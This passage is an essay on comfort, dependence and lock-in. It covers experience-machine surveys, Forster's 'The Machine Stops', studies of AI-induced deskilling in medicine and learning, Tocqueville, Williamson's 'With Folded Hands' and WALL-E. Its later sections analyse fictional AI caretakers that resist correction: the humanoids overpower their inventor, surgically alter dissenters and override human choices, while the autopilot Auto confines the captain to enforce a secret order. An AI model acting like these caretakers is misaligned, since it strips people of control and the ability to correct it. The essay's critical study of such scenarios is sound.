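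Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that greatly improves how people feel without changing their perception of the world. 29% of their participants accepted the machine, and 53% accepted the pill. People who take the pill keep their real jobs and friends, so those who refused it may have had a different reason from those who refused the machine. They may have wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances, for instance by being sad at a funeral. The pill is also closer than the machine to what Pearce proposes, and about half of the participants turned it down.

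### What survives of the refusal

In all these versions the machine or pill offers more pleasure, so a person who accepts it may still care about reality but care about pleasure more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that Boris, the person in the scenario, should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

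Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a severe mistake. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Also, people with no preference should have split about evenly between the two boxes.

A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing by living in reality. Even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real life, in case they are wrong. Moral concerns may also influence the choice, because a person living a real life can help others and a person in a simulation cannot. Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

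In the Boris experiment, the machine offered Boris far more enjoyment, but about 45% of the students still recommended reality, so status quo bias doesn't explain the whole refusal. Most people seem to believe that a life can lack something important even if the person living it never notices. But many of them would give that up for enough pleasure, and more would do so if their friends had already entered the machine.

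These results make the Loss step's central idea more credible, but they don't show that freedom or growth is among the things a contented person can lack, because none of these experimenters asked about either. Nozick's machine can simulate a lifetime of struggle and discovery, so its user would feel that she was developing. The Delta, by contrast, has a real job and real workmates but no sense of getting anywhere. Someone could therefore hate the machine because its experiences are fake and have no objection to the Delta's life.

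In a 2021 study, K. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual reality. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should try to achieve. Nobody in that world would grow, but nobody would have friends or do anything either, so it is hard to know what respondents objected to. Asking about the whole world may also have led them to judge what is right instead of what is good for those living in it.

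An experimenter could easily adapt Rowland's story to test growth. Boris could choose between two real lives that are equally happy and full of friends, but he would go on learning in only one of them. Most people would probably choose that one, since they would give up nothing for it. A more informative test would make the life without learning a little happier and see how much happiness people would give up to keep learning. The experimenter would also need to ask people who had grown up without learning much, since the rest of us may be attached to learning as De Brigard's students were to their simulated lives.

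## The Machine Stops: how dependence destroys skill

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a woman, Vashti, who thinks she is learning all the time. She is an authority on Australian music. She gives ten-minute lectures from her armchair, listens to other people's, and exchanges ideas with several thousand acquaintances over a kind of video telephone. Like almost everyone else on earth, she lives alone in a small underground room, where a worldwide Machine brings her what she needs. She has no teeth or hair, and she totters when she walks.

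Vashti and her neighbours have lost the ability to do anything for themselves. Unlike a last human being, she still wants new ideas, and nobody has trained her to hate books. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is among those who have used the story to warn about this loss of ability, called enfeeblement.

### How people lose the ability to look after themselves

Vashti's room has buttons for food, clothing, music, baths and literature. If she feels ill, medical apparatus drops from the ceiling, puts a thermometer in her mouth and lays a stethoscope on her heart. But she can't have the smaller bed she would like, because beds are the same size everywhere and offering another size would mean altering much of the Machine.

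People hardly move, so their bodies weaken. On the way to an air-ship, a passenger drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the instruction manual that everyone owns. At home the floor would lift it back to him, but here it stays where it fell, and he feels his arm to find out how his muscles failed. Then everyone walks on, and Vashti treads on the pages. Officials also keep people weak by examining babies at birth and killing any who seem likely to be strong. The narrator explains, with heavy irony, that an athlete would only have been unhappy without trees to climb.

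Vashti has also come to dislike direct experience. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, begs her to visit, but she doesn't understand why, since she can already see him on a glowing blue plate. The plate doesn't transmit slight changes of expression, but people decided long ago that a general idea of a face was good enough. When she does travel, an air-ship attendant puts out a hand to stop her falling, and Vashti is outraged because people no longer touch one another. She asks the attendant to cover the window when the Himalayas come into view, and later covers it herself over Greece, because neither view gives her any ideas.

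A few years later, the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface. Some lecturers complain that they can no longer see their subjects for themselves, but they soon find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from earlier ones. One celebrated speaker wins tremendous applause for warning his audience against first-hand ideas. He recommends studying the French Revolution through a chain of thinkers, each reporting what another thought about it.

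The engineers have a similar problem. The Machine's designers left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a part. The better an engineer knows his own job, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody alive understands "the monster as a whole".

People begin to worship the Machine, and people who think a machine is divine are unlikely to look for faults in it. Vashti used to kiss her Book in secret, but now others describe their reverence openly and pray to the lifts or the blue plates. Anyone who rejects the minimum creed, "undenominational Mechanism", risks Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface without a respirator.

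When faults do appear, people get used to them. Strange sighs spoil Vashti's music, and she complains to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine. The committee promises to forward her complaint, but after a while she hears the sighs as part of the melody. Others get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. These are adaptive preferences, like those of Elster's fox, and they are dangerous because people who no longer mind a fault stop reporting it.

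Then the beds fail to arrive, and nobody can get used to going without sleep. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. The celebrated lecturer proposes that everyone wait patiently for it to recover. As the light and air get worse, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

Finally, communication fails everywhere at once, and the hum that people have heard since birth stops. The silence kills thousands. Others crowd into the tunnels, where they fight over electric bells that no longer work or push one another on to the live rail. Everyone in the cells dies.

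### Vashti and Kuno

Vashti would never say a word against the Machine, but she isn't very happy. She is irritable, like many people of her time, and sometimes asks for euthanasia after an unsuccessful lecture. So far she hasn't got it, because deaths are not allowed to outnumber births. A hedonist could therefore criticise her life without mentioning growth.

Kuno recovers some of what his mother, Vashti, has lost. He thinks people have lost their sense of space, though they claim to have abolished space itself. He walks up and down the railway platform outside his room until he is tired, and relearns that a place is near if he can get to it quickly on foot. Then he finds the opening to an old ventilation shaft, and exercises until he can hold his pillow at arm's length for many minutes. He climbs the shaft and comes out among the hills of Wessex, but the long white worms of the Mending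 Apparatus drag him back.

Although Kuno was born stronger than most people, his progress suggests that others could recover too if they practised, but they don't want to. When he tells his mother that he found "a way of my own", he has to repeat the phrase because it means nothing to her. In *When the Machine Stops*, March-Russel reads the story as partly about this shrinking ability to imagine an alternative.

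Kuno's new abilities don't save anybody, though. He recognises the signs that the Machine is stopping, but all he can do is tell his mother, who laughs. To prevent the disaster, somebody would have had to understand the power station, and learning to climb hasn't taught Kuno that. His only remedy is to keep telling people about the hills that King Alfred saw. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* connects these hills with Forster's regret for a vanished England, and describes them as less suggestive today than the Machine.

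As he dies, Kuno tells Vashti that he has met people living on the surface and that humanity has learnt its lesson. She expects some fool to start the Machine again tomorrow. If Kuno is right, the stagnation was not permanent, though it ended only because the people living in it died. The story therefore gives little support to Lock-in.

### Forster's quarrel with Wells

Forster later called the story a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells", whose *Men Like Gods* would provoke Huxley in the same way. Forster didn't say which heaven he meant, but *A Modern Utopia* (1905) is a likely candidate. His story imagines what people would be like if they never left a room like the guest bedroom in that book. The bedroom has no corners to gather dirt, switches that warm the floor and the mattress, and a bed that tips up to air itself when the guest turns a handle.

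Wells had already explored this idea in *The Time Machine*. Its idle people, the Eloi, are about four feet tall and tire of any lesson within minutes. When one of them is drowning, the others watch and do nothing. The Time Traveller first supposes that their ancestors solved every practical problem and then no longer needed strength or intelligence: "Security sets a premium on feebleness." He later discovers that the Morlocks, who eat the Eloi, also run the machines underground. Forster's feeble people live underground with the machinery, but his story has no Morlocks, so nobody is left who can keep it running.

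The two writers also explain the decline differently. Wells's Eloi evolve over about 800,000 years, while Forster's people change much faster, through disuse, custom and the killing of strong babies.

The samurai, the ruling order in *A Modern Utopia*, must guard against softness by keeping fit and spending at least seven days a year alone in wild country without books or money. So Wells and Forster both thought comfort could weaken people, but they disagreed about whether people who knew this would act to prevent it.

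### Three claims about dependence

People who cite the story as a warning tend to run together three claims:

- Reliance on a machine erodes skill.
- Eroded skill makes a failure of the machine catastrophic.
- Reliance is bad even if the machine never fails.

The deaths in the tunnels illustrate only the claim about catastrophe. A reader could still think that Vashti was doing fine until the Machine failed. We need experiments to find out whether reliance erodes skill, and there are now quite a few.

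### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known result comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

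Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the drop and suspected overreliance, according to Fortune (2025). But the study compared two periods without randomising patients, and the later group included fewer women and more people who had sedation. Budzyń's team adjusted for such differences and still found an effect, but they could not rule out other changes between the periods. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, searched for direct evidence that AI had reduced doctors' unaided skill and found only this study.

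Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before the AI was introduced, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two were unchanged. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

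Both studies may be right. Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, while Pedersen's team tested them after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less when AI was marking growths. If that explains the Polish result, the doctors had picked up a lazy habit but hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas.

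Some doctors may even learn from the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the research team included developers of the AI system. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained without it, but they studied only six doctors.

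In all of these studies, the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. Vashti's Machine leaves her nothing to practise.

### Pupils and programmers

Vashti was born into the Machine's care, so she never learned most of the skills she lacks. Studies of learners therefore fit her situation better than studies of experts.

Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues tested nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and similar resources. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. But when the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. *Generative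 AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) explains that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", and that the hint-giving version largely prevented the harm, even though it had helped pupils more during practice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 adults, two using fraction problems and one using reading comprehension. Some participants had a chatbot that would give them answers on request, while the others worked without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

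| Trial | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could solve three with the chatbot's help but not without it. In the second trial they excluded people based on an earlier test taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that trial could easily be due to chance.

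In the second trial, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the chatbot. They had chosen to use it that way, so they may have been keener to learn, although they had done no better on the earlier test. Nobody retested the participants a day later. Some may also have been annoyed at losing the chatbot and unwilling to try hard for a flat fee, which would look like a loss of persistence.

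Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. This half was not significantly faster on average and scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz. Four of them let the assistant do everything and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, but they suggest that people can take the same help from an AI and learn very different amounts. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published an account of the trial even though it sells coding assistants, which is some reason to trust the findings.

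Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less direct. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records showed stronger signs of AI replacing practice improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had reached two elite contests, probably because people qualify for these contests by showing what they can do without AI, which keeps out those who had used it to avoid practising.

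Nobody knows how large the effect is across a whole society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning, while controlled studies measure learning only on a small scale.

Better design can evidently prevent much of the harm, but people may not choose it. Most chatbot users in Liu's second trial wanted answers, not hints. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse after it was gone. A machine that served present preferences would presumably give quick answers at almost no cost. One that served reflective preferences might give hints to someone who wanted to learn fractions and plain answers to someone who only wanted to halve a recipe.

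### Losing one skill and losing all of them

None of these experiments shows that people stopped developing. A programmer who no longer writes routine code may use the time to learn how to design larger systems. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will make people forgetful. Writing may well have made people worse at memorising long poems, but it also let them study far more than anyone could remember. People stagnate only if they lose abilities without gaining others, and a test of one ability can't show whether they gained others.

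Liu and colleagues point out that people who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, and a loss of persistence could affect almost anything a person tried to learn. Their findings on persistence are therefore the most worrying, but they are also the least secure, because one of the three trials found no clear difference.

Something like the loss of Forster's master engineers has happened on a small scale. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads and found that it had forgotten how. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the agency responsible had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. Engineers eventually worked it out again. They had lost one recipe, but they still knew chemistry and had somewhere to do experiments.

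Forster's people couldn't do this, because they had lost their strength and their interest in the physical world as well as their technical knowledge. Convenience was only one cause. Officials killed strong babies and refused to let Kuno become a father, and lecturers taught people to be ashamed of seeing things for themselves. If the Machine had done nothing but bring people what they asked for, there might have been many more people like Kuno.

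### If the Machine never stopped

Suppose a superintelligence ran the Machine and could repair every part of it, including the Mending Apparatus. People would probably lose at least as much skill as they do in the story, since they would have even less reason to practise.

Dependence on a machine can make its failure catastrophic, and this has already happened with some existing machines. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Yet flying became much safer as automation spread, so reliance on autopilots has probably saved lives overall. Forster's disaster is worse than a plane crash because everyone underground depends on the same Machine, and only the people living on the surface survive its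 collapse.

The longer people rely on the machine, the more reliable it has to be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent breakdown each year becomes about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. But a machine that improved itself might keep reducing the risk. If the chance began at one in a thousand and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. People could also keep some skills in reserve. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly in case of an attack on navigation satellites.

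A machine can also fail without stopping. Kuno complains that people built the Machine to do their will but "cannot make it do our will now". Self-repair wouldn't help with this, and might make it worse. The Mending Apparatus closed the hole through which Kuno escaped as if it were any other damage, and brought him back along with the ferns and brushwood. Ferrara (2025), in *The machines never stop. On the slippery slope of artificial intelligence*, worries about people who can no longer check what AI produces. He argues that people like to save mental effort and tend to trust AI's advice, and that trust and dependence then increase each other. Keeping human skills alive would help people check today's systems, but it might not help much with a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms even the best human experts.

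Ferrara also describes a steeper decline than the evidence supports. Liu and colleagues suggest that dependence might reinforce itself, because once people are used to instant answers, working alone feels harder and they ask for help again. But their participants used AI for only a few minutes, and the Norwegian doctors used it for months without any clear loss of skill afterwards.

It is hard to defend the claim that reliance is bad in itself, even on a machine that never breaks down. Most people today couldn't grow their own food or make an antibiotic, and few of them think their lives are worse for it. Brincker (2026), in *Thinking Through the Dream of Automation*, has a more precise complaint. She traces a series of possible harms to the loss of conditions that people need to make sense of what they experience through machines, rather than to automation itself. These conditions include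 a sense of time, the ability to find their way around, and contact with one another.

Vashti knows about the Mongols but can't recognise Asia from the air, and though she has thousands of acquaintances, she is too well-bred to shake hands with her son, Kuno. A reliable superintelligence could let her keep every button in her room and still take her to see Kuno and the hills of Wessex, but it would have to offer her things she has already said she doesn't want.

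## With Folded Hands and WALL-E: caretakers that people cannot dismiss

Forster's Machine rarely has to restrain anyone, because hardly anyone except Kuno wants to see the surface. Tocqueville, Jack Williamson and the makers of *WALL-E* pay more attention to the caretaker and to what happens when someone tries to get rid of it.

### Tocqueville's elected guardians

Tocqueville expected democratic nations to end up with guardians rather than tyrants. Such a guardian would cover society with small, complicated rules. It would seldom force people to act but constantly stop them from acting, until their will was "softened, bent, and guided".

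He thought people would accept this because they would elect the guardian themselves. They want both to be led and to be free, and an election lets them feel that they are both. They stop being dependent only long enough to choose a master, and then become dependent again.

For this reason he thought freedom mattered more in small things than in great ones. Oppressive orders on great matters are rare and burden few people, while petty rules affect everyone daily. People don't revolt over a permit for a garden shed, but a man who has had to ask permission for everything since childhood may stop making plans that require it.

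Tocqueville still much preferred an elected guardian to an unelected one. He wrote that the worst form of democratic despotism would give the same powers to a person or body that answered to nobody. He also proposed safeguards, including associations of private citizens, a free press and independent courts. He defended formal procedures, though they irritate people in a hurry, because they slow down the strong and give the weak time to look around.

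In 1956 the economist Friedrich Hayek recommended the chapter for its insight into the psychological effects of the welfare state, according to the introduction to *The Despotism of Democratic Nations*, a reprint from that year. Later events weakened this reading, at least as far as Lock-in is concerned. In 1979 British voters, many of whom had grown up with free health care and council housing, elected Margaret Thatcher, who had promised to reduce the role of the state. They could still change their government after three decades of being looked after, though three decades is a short time and all of Tocqueville's safeguards were still working.

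### The humanoids and their directive

No human controls the robot caretakers in Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Underhill, who sells clumsy household robots in the small town of Two Rivers, finds a new shop offering sleek black machines called humanoids. A single brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all, and their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Astounding Science Fiction first published the story in 1947, with a warning in the tagline that serving mankind was good but protecting it meant destroying it.

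The humanoids arrive as salesmen and offer every household a free trial, which Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts. The machine cleans the house, gives her daughter a music lesson and does her hair. In the extract that Barnes & Noble publishes, Underhill loses his customers, then his bank loan and finally his business. He tells a humanoid that he would rather take care of himself, and it replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

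It also suggests that he consult his attorney. But all the judges and attorneys soon have humanoid assistants, and the court takes only a few days to evict him. Humanoids also help the police and run the bank. Tocqueville's safeguards therefore stop working before most people in Two Rivers have any reason to use them.

The directive requires the humanoids both to obey people and to protect them, without ranking the two. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares it with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must obey people except where obedience would let a human being come to harm. The humanoids behave as if Sledge, their inventor, had given them the same ranking. At first they take orders, and one tells Underhill that it will leave if Aurora asks. Once they are in charge, they always put protection first. They sometimes put service above obedience too. When Underhill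 asks for doorknobs so that he can get into his own bathroom without calling a machine, the humanoid answers that people don't need to open doors.

Sledge, now an old man lodging above the Underhills' garage, describes a planet he toured after the humanoids had finished improving it. They had banned most active sports as too dangerous, and science because laboratories can create danger. They rationed alcohol and supervised sex. People could still play cards or walk in the park, with a humanoid watching.

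The same reasoning produces every one of these bans. Suppose a swim in a lake carries a one-in-a-million chance of drowning. A swimmer weighs that against the pleasure of swimming and goes in. A machine that counts only the danger will choose the sofa over the lake, even if the chance is one in a billion. Because the directive sets no acceptable level of risk, after each ban the machine moves on to the next most dangerous activity.

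Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* praises the story's "remorseless logic" and finds the novel that followed it more hopeful. The logic is remorseless only if harm means just injury and distress. If the humanoids also counted an idle life as harm, they would have to weigh it against the risk of drowning and might let people swim.

The humanoids notice that idle people are unhappy, but they treat the unhappiness directly, with brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis. One man crosses mountains and burning lava to shoot Sledge, and the humanoids operate on him. He wakes with a silly grin, whispering that he likes the humanoids because they exist to make men happy. Unlike Huxley's Controllers, who shape people before they can object, the humanoids operate on people who already have.

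By the end of the story, Sledge's last weapon has failed and the humanoids have operated on him to remove his memory of inventing them. Underhill has seen the result and is afraid of being next, so he lies to the humanoid driving him home and says he is perfectly happy. A survey of Two Rivers a year later would find almost everyone content, but nobody could learn anything from it, because people who weren't content would have had the operation or learned to pretend.

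### Why Sledge cannot change the directive

Sledge created the humanoids after a war in which armies used his discovery to ruin his planet. He no longer trusted people, and some politicians wanted to use his machines to loot other worlds, so he built the central brain to protect its directive from all human meddling. He added an exemption for himself that barred the humanoids from touching him or interfering with him unless he asked.

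When he saw what he had done, he went to the central brain to rewrite the directive so that people could risk their lives if they chose. The humanoids ignored the exemption and overpowered him, explaining that he was as dangerous as any other man now that he wanted to change the directive. They also took the earlier attempt on his life as proof that their defences were too weak, and prepared to move the whole population to other planets.

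This is the strictest kind of Lock-in, and it comes from a reasonable precaution. A control that let Sledge correct the machines would also have let a dictator capture them. He could have shared it among several people or made it harder to use, but any control that good people could use carried some risk that bad people would use it too. He chose to eliminate that risk entirely because he was sure the directive was right.

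The story gives less support to the other steps of the argument. The humanoids don't supply what people now want, since Underhill wants his shop and his doorknobs, and the people in their care do mind. Sledge says he found something worse than war and crime, which he calls "utter futility". Only those who have had the operation are both safe and content.

Williamson explained in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder where well-meant inventions might lead. He started from the idea that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". Much later he realised that the feeling in the story came from his early childhood on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Mexico. His mother, frightened of the place, kept him in a crib too long. He felt overprotected by people he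 loved and so couldn't hate.

That may be why Aurora is such a convincing convert. Her humanoid is kind to her, and Underhill gives in when she starts to cry at the thought of sending it away. But Williamson told McCaffery that any utopia without technology was "simply wrongheaded", and that people would have to work out how to use it. Tocqueville's comparison with parents also requires that the child eventually leave the crib, and the humanoids have no plan to let anyone out.

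### Life aboard the Axiom

*WALL-E* began as an idea about people leaving Earth and forgetting to turn off one little robot, according to Christianity Today. Andrew Stanton directed and co-wrote the film. In 2805, rubbish covers the planet, and the robot, WALL-E, is still compacting it. A giant corporation, Buy n Large, had sent the population away on a five-year cruise while its machines cleaned up, but the cruise has lasted 700 years.

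The passengers of the starship Axiom ride in hovering chairs and drink their meals through straws. They talk on screens to people floating beside them. When they hear over a loudspeaker that blue is the new red, they press a button that turns their red suits blue. Portraits of the ship's captains show each one fatter than the last, and an old company message warns of slight bone loss from low gravity. Robots look after the babies and teach them that the company, Buy n Large, is their very best friend.

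An autopilot called Auto runs the ship, which leaves the captain with little to do except make the morning announcements. In 2110 the head of Buy n Large decided that Earth was too poisonous to save and secretly ordered the autopilots to take control and never go back. So when a probe returns with a living seedling, which should send the ship home, Auto has another robot steal it. When the captain argues that the plant proves the old order wrong, Auto replies that this is irrelevant.

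None of the passengers chose this life. Their ancestors booked a holiday, and nobody told the descendants that it had become permanent. The ship's machines satisfy many of their small wishes, such as for drinks and blue suits, but Auto keeps them in space because it still enforces an order from a man who has been dead for centuries. No living person wished for this, and the captain wants to disobey the order once he learns of it. Auto is therefore a poor example of a machine that gives people too much of what they want.

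*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) provides some evidence on whether a real AI would choose as Auto does. It used a language model to recall the decisions that machines face in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to suggest alternatives. One question was what WALL-E should do with the seedling. People then voted on which actions they would want. The fictional machines' choices agreed with the votes 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a modern AI model and 95.8% for the same model given a written list of rules, or constitution.

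The figure for fictional machines probably reflects what makes a good plot, since WALL-E would have much less story if Auto welcomed the plant. Another result is more relevant to the secret order. When Sermanet and colleagues gave the model a hostile prompt, its agreement with the votes fell to 23.3% without the constitution but was 92.3% with it, so good rules may help a machine resist bad instructions. However, people had labelled answers to only 51 questions, and choosing an answer is much easier than running a ship. An AI that usually chooses well could also be impossible to overrule when it chooses badly.

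### How the passengers get out

The recovery starts by accident when WALL-E, who has stowed away to follow the probe he loves, bumps into a passenger called Mary and switches off her screen. She looks up, sees the stars, and notices that the ship has a swimming pool. She later meets John, whom WALL-E has also knocked out of his routine, and they play in the pool together.

Meanwhile the captain has some dirt from WALL-E analysed, asks the computer what earth is, and stays up late learning about the sea and dancing. When Auto tells him that everyone will survive on the Axiom, he shouts that he wants to live. Auto confines him to his quarters. WALL-E and a crowd of malfunctioning robots fight to return the plant to the machine that can send the ship home, while the captain struggles to his feet, takes a few unsteady steps and switches Auto to manual. The closing credits show people and robots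 farming, fishing and building towns.

Nietzsche warns that the soil may become too poor for anything tall to grow, and Forster's underground population dies when the Machine stops, but the people aboard the Axiom recover in a few days. Whether they could is easier to judge by considering their bodies, knowledge and motivation separately.

Seven hundred years is about 28 generations, far too few for people to evolve into anything like Wells's Eloi. A baby born on the Axiom could probably learn to walk and read as easily as one born in 2008. Even the adults might grow stronger than one would expect. In 1990 Maria Fiatarone and her colleagues reported that frail nursing-home residents of about ninety had more than doubled their leg strength after eight weeks of weight training. But those residents had once been strong, and nobody knows how much bones would strengthen if they had never carried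 much weight.

A society can also recover knowledge if it has kept the records. In the late nineteenth century, Jewish settlers in Palestine began raising their children in Hebrew, which had not been an everyday spoken language for well over a thousand years. Millions of people now speak it. However, Jews had never stopped praying and writing in Hebrew. In WALL-E, the captain has to ask a robot to show him how to open a book, and he promises the children that they will grow pizza plants. His people would surely starve in their first winter without the ship's stores and robots. They still depend on machines after they land, but the machines now help them with work they have chosen.

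Motivation is the least certain part. The captain's curiosity returns almost as soon as he has something to be curious about, which fits the way children set themselves challenges without any reward. But if curiosity survives so easily, it is odd that it took 700 years to appear. The captain needed a plant to go home, but any of his predecessors could have asked what dancing was. Stanton might reply that they never met WALL-E. In that case, the passengers owe their freedom to an accident that a slightly more careful autopilot would have prevented.

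The passengers in WALL-E also owe their escape to the autopilot's manual switch, which Buy n Large left on the bridge where a weak and untrained captain could reach it. Sledge left no such switch on Wing IV, and if the captain had faced the humanoids, they would have operated on him because of his curiosity. The happy ending therefore depends as much on how the company built its autopilot as on human nature.

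### What Stanton intended, and the fat passengers

Stanton has usually denied that he set out to warn anybody. In CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, he said that he doesn't start writing with a theme in mind, and that he wanted the humans' decline to amplify the love story. About halfway through, he realized the theme was "irrational love defeats life's programming". He said that people fall into habits and routines and often use them to avoid living. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall-E'*, he added that humans can be more robotic than machines, and that it takes a random act of love to break their routines.

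Stanton had noticed that viewers found opposite messages in the film. In *WALL-E Andrew Stanton Interview*, he attributed this to the viewers and said he had chosen every element to support the love story. The Mary Sue's *WALL-E Director Andrew Stanton Revisits the Classic Pixar Film* reports that the rise of Apple and Amazon also inspired him. By his own account, the passengers' problem is distraction. Comfort makes the distraction easier to keep up, but they could be just as distracted without it.

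The film's most persistent critics object to how he showed this. Daniel Engber argued in Slate in July 2008 that the film equates fat bodies with a greedy, wasteful society, as if the same vice had ruined both the passengers and the planet. He said the comparison works only for viewers who already believe that fat people are lazy and weak-willed. Body weight is strongly heritable, and many thin people consume a great deal.

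Stanton replied in interviews that he had not meant to portray fat, lazy consumers. He had learned about the bone loss that astronauts suffer in space, and he wanted the passengers to look like enormous babies because machines had never let them grow up. This is very close to Tocqueville's perpetual childhood. The film partly supports him, since the passengers are friendly and quick to help, John and Mary catch the sliding infants when the ship tilts, and the captain is a hero.

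I think this clears Stanton of contempt for the passengers but doesn't fully answer Engber. Viewers see the bodies before they learn about bone loss, and they understand at once that something has gone wrong with these people. The film relies on viewers' existing prejudice for that reaction. It then marks the captain's recovery by having him stand up, although someone who uses a wheelchair can run a business or write a symphony without standing. The passengers' real problem is that they have no projects of their own, which would be harder to draw.

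### Who could leave, and who wanted to

All five works include at least the possibility of someone who doesn't fit in. They differ in what stops that person from leaving.

| Work | Who wants to leave | Who is able to | What stops the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* | Anyone who feels differently | Everyone | They take their own discontent for madness |
| *Brave New World* | Helmholtz and a few other Alphas | Those whom the Controllers exile | Conditioning and, in the lower castes, brain damage |
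| "The Machine Stops" | Kuno | Kuno, briefly | Weakness, worship of the Machine and fear of the surface |
| "With Folded Hands" | Sledge, Underhill and many others | Nobody for long | The humanoids, by force and surgery |
| *WALL-E* | The captain, once he learns about Earth | Nobody until he turns the switch | Ignorance, distraction and Auto |

Williamson's humanoids control people mostly by force, whereas nobody forces Nietzsche's last human beings to live as they do, so preventing Lock-in requires a different remedy in each case. Underhill already knows exactly what is wrong, and an off switch on Wing IV would have saved him. The last human beings wouldn't touch an off switch even if there were one in every room, so they would first have to see that something is wrong. The Axiom's passengers need both the switch, which Buy n Large provided, and the awareness that something is wrong, which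 they get from WALL-E.

Sledge's case also shows that being able to leave may not help much if the caretaker keeps expanding. He stayed free for nearly fifty years by moving from planet to planet, but the humanoids always followed. Helmholtz's exile is more secure because the Controllers don't want to make the people on the islands happy.

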